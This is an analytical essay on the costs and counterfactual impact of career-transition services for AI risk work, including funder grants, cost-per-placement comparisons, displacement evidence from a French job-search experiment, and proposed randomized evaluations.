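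The renewal is some evidence that Successif's private figures were respectable, but not strong evidence, because a funder that had become more worried about AI might have renewed the grant despite mediocre results. Successif could publish a total without identifying anyone, and it is hard to think of a good reason not to.

### What 80,000 Hours means by "supported"

80,000 Hours says its "support, resources, and research" have helped over 1,000 people shift their careers to tackle risks from AI. That figure would include someone who had three calls with an advisor and got a job through a headhunting list, and it might also include someone who read several articles and then changed careers alone.

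The figure has no start date and covers every career stage, so it includes students choosing a first job as well as people leaving established careers. Dividing it by the number of advising calls would also be misleading, because some of the 1,000 people may never have had a call.

The roughly 40 headhunting placements are a much better guide to what 80,000 Hours does for employers, because each involves a particular person and a particular job. They are weak evidence about the advising, though, because headhunters can suggest people who have never spoken to an advisor.

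### Grants and staff

The same funder has supported Successif, HIP and Consultants for Impact. Its published grants include:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successif | 2023, amount updated March 2024 | $778,570 | Career advice for experienced professionals (two grants) |
| Successif | 2024 | $1,149,000 | Advising on careers in AI risk, over two years |
| Consultants for Impact | June 2024 | $318,000 | Pilot of a career transition fellowship |
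| HIP | January 2025 | $251,110 | General support, over two years |
| Successif | June 2025 | $227,000 | RAISEimpact |

Open Philanthropy described the earliest Successif grants as part of its work to build up the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks. The same funding area supported Consultants for Impact, but HIP's grant came from an area that Longterm Wiki labels "Effective Giving & Careers". This fits HIP's broader scope. A participant who stays in banking and gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities is a success for HIP but contributes nothing to reducing AI risk. The funder may therefore be satisfied with Successif and HIP for different reasons.

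The grants to Successif total about $2.15 million. The $227,000 for RAISEimpact, listed in Good Ventures' *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* (2025), pays for advice to organizations and shouldn't count as a cost of helping individuals. Excluding it leaves about $1.93 million.

HIP has had a much smaller budget. It also received $320,000 in May 2022, before it launched the course or the directory. Its impact estimate for 2025 ($2.5 million) and its reported multiplier (16.2) imply that it spent about $154,000 that year. The January 2025 grant, if spread evenly, would cover about four-fifths of that.

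HIP also did better than it had predicted. In its 2024 appeal, it expected 35 transitions in 2025 on a budget of $136,000, or 50 on a budget of $191,000, which would have paid for a director of programs for half the year. It reported over 50 while spending, by the estimate above, well under $191,000. Because HIP published its forecast in advance, this is better evidence of competence than most of the figures in this section, although HIP itself decides what counts as a transition.

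With 1.6 full-time staff, HIP achieved about 31 transitions per full-time worker, not counting its volunteers. If HIP grows to 14 people, it would need about 440 transitions a year to keep the same ratio. It hopes for "hundreds", so it may reach that number. Even at the bottom of the advertised salary ranges, the four jobs it was hiring for in autumn 2026 would add $260,000 a year to its salary costs, more than the largest budget it proposed for 2025.

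The table includes no grants from 2026, and the two-year grants to Successif and HIP should both run out by early 2027. HIP must therefore have found, or expect to find, much more money than the table shows.

80,000 Hours is much larger. It reported in early 2026 that it had reached 50 staff. Many of them work on projects such as videos, the podcast and the website, so the headcount is of little use for estimating the cost of advising.

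### A worked comparison of costs

A donor might compare services by cost per transition and support the cheapest. HIP's cost in 2025 was about $3,100 per transition ($154,000 divided by 50). Successif's two-year grant is worth $574,500 a year, but its number of placements isn't public. If it made 25 placements a year, each would cost about $23,000, and HIP would look more than seven times as cost-effective.

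The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. All the assumptions are invented. The first is that 12 of HIP's 50 transitions, and all of Successif's, were into jobs in AI risk. The second adds $28,800 for the time of HIP's volunteer facilitators, based on 36 groups, 20 hours for each group and $40 an hour. The third is that half of Successif's money pays for training, research and services for employers instead of advising.

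| Calculation | HIP | Successif |
|---|---|---|
| All transitions | $154,000 ÷ 50 = $3,080 | $574,500 ÷ 25 = $22,980 |
| Only jobs in AI risk | $154,000 ÷ 12 = $12,833 | $22,980 |
| Volunteers' time included | $182,800 ÷ 12 = $15,233 | $22,980 |
| Only Successif's advising costs | $15,233 | $287,250 ÷ 25 = $11,490 |

Successif now looks cheaper, although neither organization has changed what it does. HIP also spends money on the directory and on encouraging donations, so some of its costs should arguably be subtracted too, which would change the result again.

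The comparison also depends heavily on the figure of 25 placements a year. Only Successif and perhaps its funder can supply the actual number. At 50 placements a year, Successif would look cheaper than HIP if the donor counted only jobs in AI risk, while at five it would look far more expensive in every row.

Even accurate cost figures would not show what kind of job each person got. One service might place ten people in junior administrative jobs for the same amount that another spends placing one head of security at an AI company. A donor would have to decide how much more the security job is worth before calling either service efficient.

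Coefficient Giving could make the comparison much easier, since it also funds 80,000 Hours. It could ask each service how many of its users wanted a paid job in AI risk, how many held one a year later, how senior those jobs were, and how much it had spent helping those users, then publish the answers in one place. Elena could look up her odds, and Successif could try to show that its more expensive service is worth the money.

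## How much of a placement a service can take credit for

Even if every service published its placements and costs, a donor couldn't tell how much good the money had done. Suppose Elena takes HIP's course and becomes head of operations at an AI safety nonprofit. HIP would count one career transition. But she might have made the move anyway, the nonprofit might have hired someone almost as good, and the publishing company she left would have lost its operations director.

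Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with the service and what would have happened without it. The estimate depends on whether the service caused the move, how much better the person is than the employer's next-best candidate, and what the person's old job contributed.

### A formula for added value

A simple estimate combines the three:

Added value = *N* × *p* × (*H* − *R*) − *G*

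*N* is the number of transitions, and *p* is the probability that the service caused a given transition. *H* is the value of the hire's work, and *R* is the value of the work the next-best candidate would have done. *G* is the value of the work people gave up when the service caused them to move.

Suppose a service has 50 transitions and a 30 percent chance of having caused each one, so the expected number it caused is 50 × 0.3 = 15. If the runner-up for each post would have been worth 80 percent as much as the person hired (*R* = 0.8), the service has added 15 × 0.2 = 3 hires' worth of work. If the posts would otherwise have stayed empty, *R* is zero and the service has added all 15. If five of the 15 posts would have stayed empty and runners-up would have filled the other ten, it has added 5 + (10 × 0.2) = 7.

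These results assume that the old jobs contributed nothing. If each of the 15 people left a job a fifth as valuable as the new one, and nobody replaced them, *G* is 3 and the first service has achieved nothing. Elena's publishing company does little about AI risk and can hire another operations director, so her *G* is small. *G* could be large for an official who leaves pandemic preparedness, or for a banker who donated much of her salary and can no longer afford to.

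Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) built these adjustments into a unit of measurement. One unit is roughly the impact of making a top candidate appear from nowhere and take an average job at an animal advocacy nonprofit. Because the unit is based on an extra candidate rather than an extra filled post, it accounts for the possibility that the employer would otherwise have hired someone else. The organization estimated that its online course had produced five units, counting only people it knew had found relevant paid jobs.

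The formula treats causation as all or nothing, but a service often only makes a move happen sooner. If Elena would have found the same job six months later without HIP, and HIP values the job over 30 months, it should claim a fifth of the value. Someone who thinks only 12 useful months remain would credit HIP with half.

Credit is also harder to assign when people use several services. Moneer took advice from four organizations. If losing any one of them would have made him give up, each can truthfully claim to have caused his career change, and a funder who adds up their reports will count him four times. If any one would have been enough, no single organization made a difference, although the four together did. A funder can use the formula to judge one service at a time, but can't add the results to get the services' combined effect.

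### HIP's estimate of $2.5 million

High Impact Professionals (HIP) estimates that its work in 2025 had a counterfactual impact worth $2.5 million, or 16.2 times its implied costs of about $154,000. The $2.5 million is the value HIP puts on people's work and future donations, not money anyone has received.

For each career change, High Impact Professionals estimates the annual impact of the role, adjusts it for an "individual counterfactual" and a "program counterfactual", and counts the result for two and a half years, or for the length of the contract if that is shorter. This limit is cautious if the person stays for a decade. High Impact Professionals also gives skilled volunteering a token value and adds a little to hires through the talent directory for the time the employer saved.

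For donation pledges, HIP uses values from Giving What We Can. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* recommends claiming $10,000 for recruiting someone to the 10% Pledge, a lifetime promise to give at least a tenth of one's income, and $2,000 for a temporary Trial Pledge. The $10,000 is already heavily discounted, since the average new 10% pledger will donate roughly $100,000 over a lifetime.

HIP counted about 70 new pledges in 2025, including 18 10% Pledges. If the other 52 were Trial Pledges, the full set of pledges was worth $284,000, or $232,000 at the older rate of $1,000 per Trial Pledge. Pledges therefore make up about a tenth of the $2.5 million. Nearly all the rest, roughly $2.2 million, must come from the 50 or so career transitions, at about $44,000 each.

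In 2024, High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported over $1.8 million from 36 career changes and 26 pledges. A similar calculation for that year gives about $47,000 per change. HIP's total seems to have grown because it supported more transitions, not because it valued each one more highly.

The pledges alone would cover HIP's costs, but the high multiplier depends on how much of the $44,000 a donor accepts:

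| Share of HIP's value for transitions that the donor accepts | Total impact | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| All | $2.5 million | 16.2 |
| Half | $1.39 million | 9.0 |
| A tenth | $506,000 | 3.3 |
| None | $284,000 | 1.8 |

The formula helps judge the $44,000. With a 30 percent chance of causation and a 20 percent advantage over the next candidate, HIP could claim 6 percent of the value of each job. For 6 percent to come to $44,000 over two and a half years, the average job would have to be worth about $295,000 a year. If HIP could claim 25 percent, about $71,000 a year would be enough. HIP's memo on its method omits the two numbers a donor most needs, which are the average value of a job and the average discount.

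HIP judges its own contribution to a placement, using information from employers. HIP co-founder Devon Fritz said in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *How to use your career to help the world* (2026), that HIP considers how much its course contributed to a person's move. It also asks the employer how much better the hire is than the next-best candidate. If the difference is tiny, HIP concludes that it added little.

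It is right to ask employers how their hire compares with the runner-up, but they aren't neutral judges. A manager who has just chosen someone is unlikely to say that the runner-up was equally good, and knows the runner-up only from the hiring process. Neither Fritz nor the memo mentions subtracting the value of the person's old job. HIP acknowledges that measuring career changes is hard, and has asked other organizations how they do it.

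The multiplier also seems to leave out participants' time. The 216 participants in 2025 each spent at least 21 hours on the course, or about 4,500 hours in total. At an assumed $40 an hour, that time is worth $181,000, more than HIP's own costs, and including it would reduce the multiplier to about 7.5. A donor who wants to know what a donation achieves can reasonably leave this time out, since participants choose to spend it and get something in return.

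### The replacement objection

Tony Gao objected that HIP might be adding to an oversupply of candidates, which is in effect a claim that *H* − *R* is close to zero. Friedrich replied in the High Impact Professionals discussion that the top candidate for an experienced role is often much stronger than the next, and that some participants create new posts. Another donor's sense of the market was that experienced people were scarcer than people in their 20s.

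Friedrich's point about top candidates is plausible even when there are many applicants. If ability is normally distributed, the best of five candidates is on average about 0.67 standard deviations better than the second best, and the best of 20 is still about 0.46 better. But employers can't see ability directly. If their scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, their first choice will outperform their second by only half as much on average, or about 0.23 standard deviations among 20 candidates. The gap is wider if a few people are far better than everyone else, as Friedrich's reply suggests.

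In a fundraising appeal, High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported that Family Empowerment Media, a charity, called HIP's talent directory its top source of "high-quality candidates" and had hired two people through it. The directory supplied 30 percent of the candidates who reached the final stage of one operations hiring round. The other 70 percent came from elsewhere, so the charity would probably have found someone without HIP, though perhaps a weaker candidate.

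High Impact Professionals has more than 200 "Top Candidate" nominations, which also show that good runners-up exist. According to its *More sharing of top candidates*, some nominees weren't hired because another candidate was even better. The nominations can't show how common strong runners-up are, because an employer with a weak second choice has nobody to nominate.

The employer surveys by BlueDot, Barnes and MATS Research mainly asked what organizations look for, so they don't settle the question. A better survey would ask managers to score all their finalists before making an offer, without knowing which service sent each one. The difference between the top two scores would estimate *H* − *R* much better than a manager's memory, and employers who already use work tests could provide it with almost no extra effort.

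One participant's contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy illustrates Friedrich's other argument, about new posts. The office hadn't planned to explore the subject of the contract, so there was probably no runner-up. The participant also said HIP played a pivotal part in restarting the job search. *R* still may not be zero, because the office might have spent the money on something else useful. It may not be zero for founders either, because their new organizations compete with existing ones for grants and staff.

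### The French displacement experiment

The best evidence on whether helping some job seekers hurts others comes from a French program that Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013). Participants were under 30, had at least a two-year college diploma and had been unemployed for more than six months, or for more than 12 of the previous 18. Private agencies helped them find vacancies, write résumés and prepare for interviews. An agency earned a third of its fee when someone joined, a third when that person took a job meant to last at least six months, and a third if the job did last that long.

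An ordinary trial compares people who get help with people who don't. If the two groups compete for the same jobs, every job that a helped person takes from an unhelped one makes the program look better, both by raising the helped group's success rate and by lowering the other group's. The researchers avoided this by randomizing in two steps. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets to offer help to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers. Within each market, they then chose at random who would get the offer. The markets at 0 percent showed what happened when nobody got help.

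After eight months, people assigned to the program were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. Crépon and colleagues found that these gains didn't last and came partly at the expense of eligible people who got no help. They concluded that the program had very little net benefit.

Crépon and colleagues' 2012 slides gave preliminary estimates, which show how misleading the ordinary comparison can be. The figures are differences in the share of people with a lasting job after six months, in percentage points:

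| Group | People offered help, compared with others in the same area | People not offered help, compared with areas without the program | People offered help, compared with areas without the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +2.8 | −0.9 | +1.9 |
| Men | +5.1 | −3.9 | +1.2 |
| Women | +1.6 | +0.8 | +2.4 |

An ordinary trial would have shown a gain of 5.1 points for men in the program. Compared with men in areas without the program, their gain was 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Women showed no sign of displacing each other. Among men, displacement was about 5.5 points in weak labor markets and 1.7 points in stronger ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

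AI risk work differs from this setting in several ways. The French study counted jobs, but a service can do good without adding any if it puts a better manager in an existing one. Elena's rival may also take a job at another AI safety organization that couldn't find anyone, in which case the field gains more than the difference between the two of them. And experienced candidates usually have a job already, so whoever is turned down is less likely to end up unemployed.

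On the other hand, a field where hundreds of people apply for one post looks more like the weak labor markets, where displacement among men was worst. The French percentages don't transfer to AI safety, but the experiment shows that a service can help its own users while much of their gain comes from displacing other job seekers. A service that follows up only its own users would not detect this.

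### Why good success rates can mislead

The other main source of error is selection bias, which arises when the people a service helps differ from those it doesn't in ways that affect the result. Suppose that 100 people apply to a service whose advice is useless. Thirty are so determined that 40 percent of them will change careers whatever happens, while only 5 percent of the other 70 will. The service admits 20 of the determined people and five of the others. About 33 percent of the people it admits will change careers, compared with about 10 percent of those it rejects. The service appears to more than triple the chance of a career change, but the whole difference comes from whom it admitted.

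The better a service screens its applicants, the harder it is to tell how much the service helped them. Every service described here prefers motivated applicants, and a group that drops out as rarely as HIP's participants would probably do well at many things. HIP's success rate of about one in four is therefore a reasonable guide to how often people like its participants change careers, but not to how much the course improves their chances.

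Asking people whether a service helped them doesn't establish how much credit it deserves. Someone who enjoyed the sessions and then got a job will naturally connect the two, and may not know what she would have done alone. Successif reported in an article that, according to a preliminary evaluation, its workshops for women had helped participants present their accomplishments to employers. But participants could get better at interviews and still receive no more offers. A reader of the article suggested that feeling better is still a benefit, especially when the obstacle was in the person's own mind. That helps the advisee, but a donor concerned with AI risk is paying to reduce that risk.

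Probably Good, which gives career advice across many causes, reported that, over about a year and a half, more than 380 people took a positive step, such as volunteering or learning a skill, more than 190 changed their career plans and more than 85 moved into careers it considers impactful. On these figures, counting changed plans rather than career moves as successes would make a service look more than twice as effective. A reader asked how Probably Good separates the effects of its help from moves that would have happened anyway, particularly in a tough job market, which is a question all the services should be ready to answer.

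### Tests the services could run

A lottery among equally suitable applicants, like the one suggested earlier for 80,000 Hours, would deal with selection bias, because determined people would be about equally common among those admitted and those turned away. Animal Advocacy Careers, whose trials provide the closest existing evidence, used its study of the online course to roughly estimate the course's added value in 2021. For later participants, it relied on interviews with people who had found jobs. Interviews are easier to repeat every year, but they again depend on people guessing what they would have done otherwise.

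HIP could run such a lottery because it seems to get several times as many applicants as it has places. In each round, it could fill half of its roughly 100 places by ranking applicants, as it does now, and draw the other 50 people at random from a larger group of good applicants. Those not drawn would get the free workbook and could apply again after a year. If 25 percent of the people drawn changed careers, compared with 15 percent of those not drawn, HIP would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would take five rounds, or a little under two years at three rounds a year.

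To detect a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20 to 25 percent, HIP would need about 1,100 people in each group, which would take seven years. It would do better to share a trial with 80,000 Hours or to also measure earlier results, such as how many people reached an interview.

High Impact Professionals (HIP) already turns most applicants away, so some people who need help will miss out with or without a lottery. When HIP can't tell two applicants apart, drawing lots is at least as fair as an arbitrary choice. It could also save staff time on the closest decisions, and HIP says selection is the step that limits its reach.

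A service that won't use a lottery could compare applicants just above its admission threshold with those just below. Successif scores applications against a rubric, so it may already have most of the data. Applicants one point apart are probably similarly motivated, so a large difference in their later careers would suggest that the advising helped. This method needs many applicants near the threshold, and it fails if staff move favorites across it.

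None of these tests would measure displacement among outsiders. The French method can't be used because AI safety is one small international job market, which can't be divided into 235 separate ones. But 80,000 Hours could randomize vacancies instead of people. It gets more headhunting requests than it can handle, so it could choose by lottery among requests of similar importance, then record how soon each employer filled the post and how the employer rated the hire a year later.

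That comparison would account for the runner-up automatically, because employers without a headhunting list would hire whoever they could find. Only about one hire in six appears on an 80,000 Hours list, so the average difference between the two groups would probably be small, and measuring it reliably could take many hundreds of vacancies. 80,000 Hours ran 187 searches in a quarter and is the only one of these services that could collect that many within a year or two.
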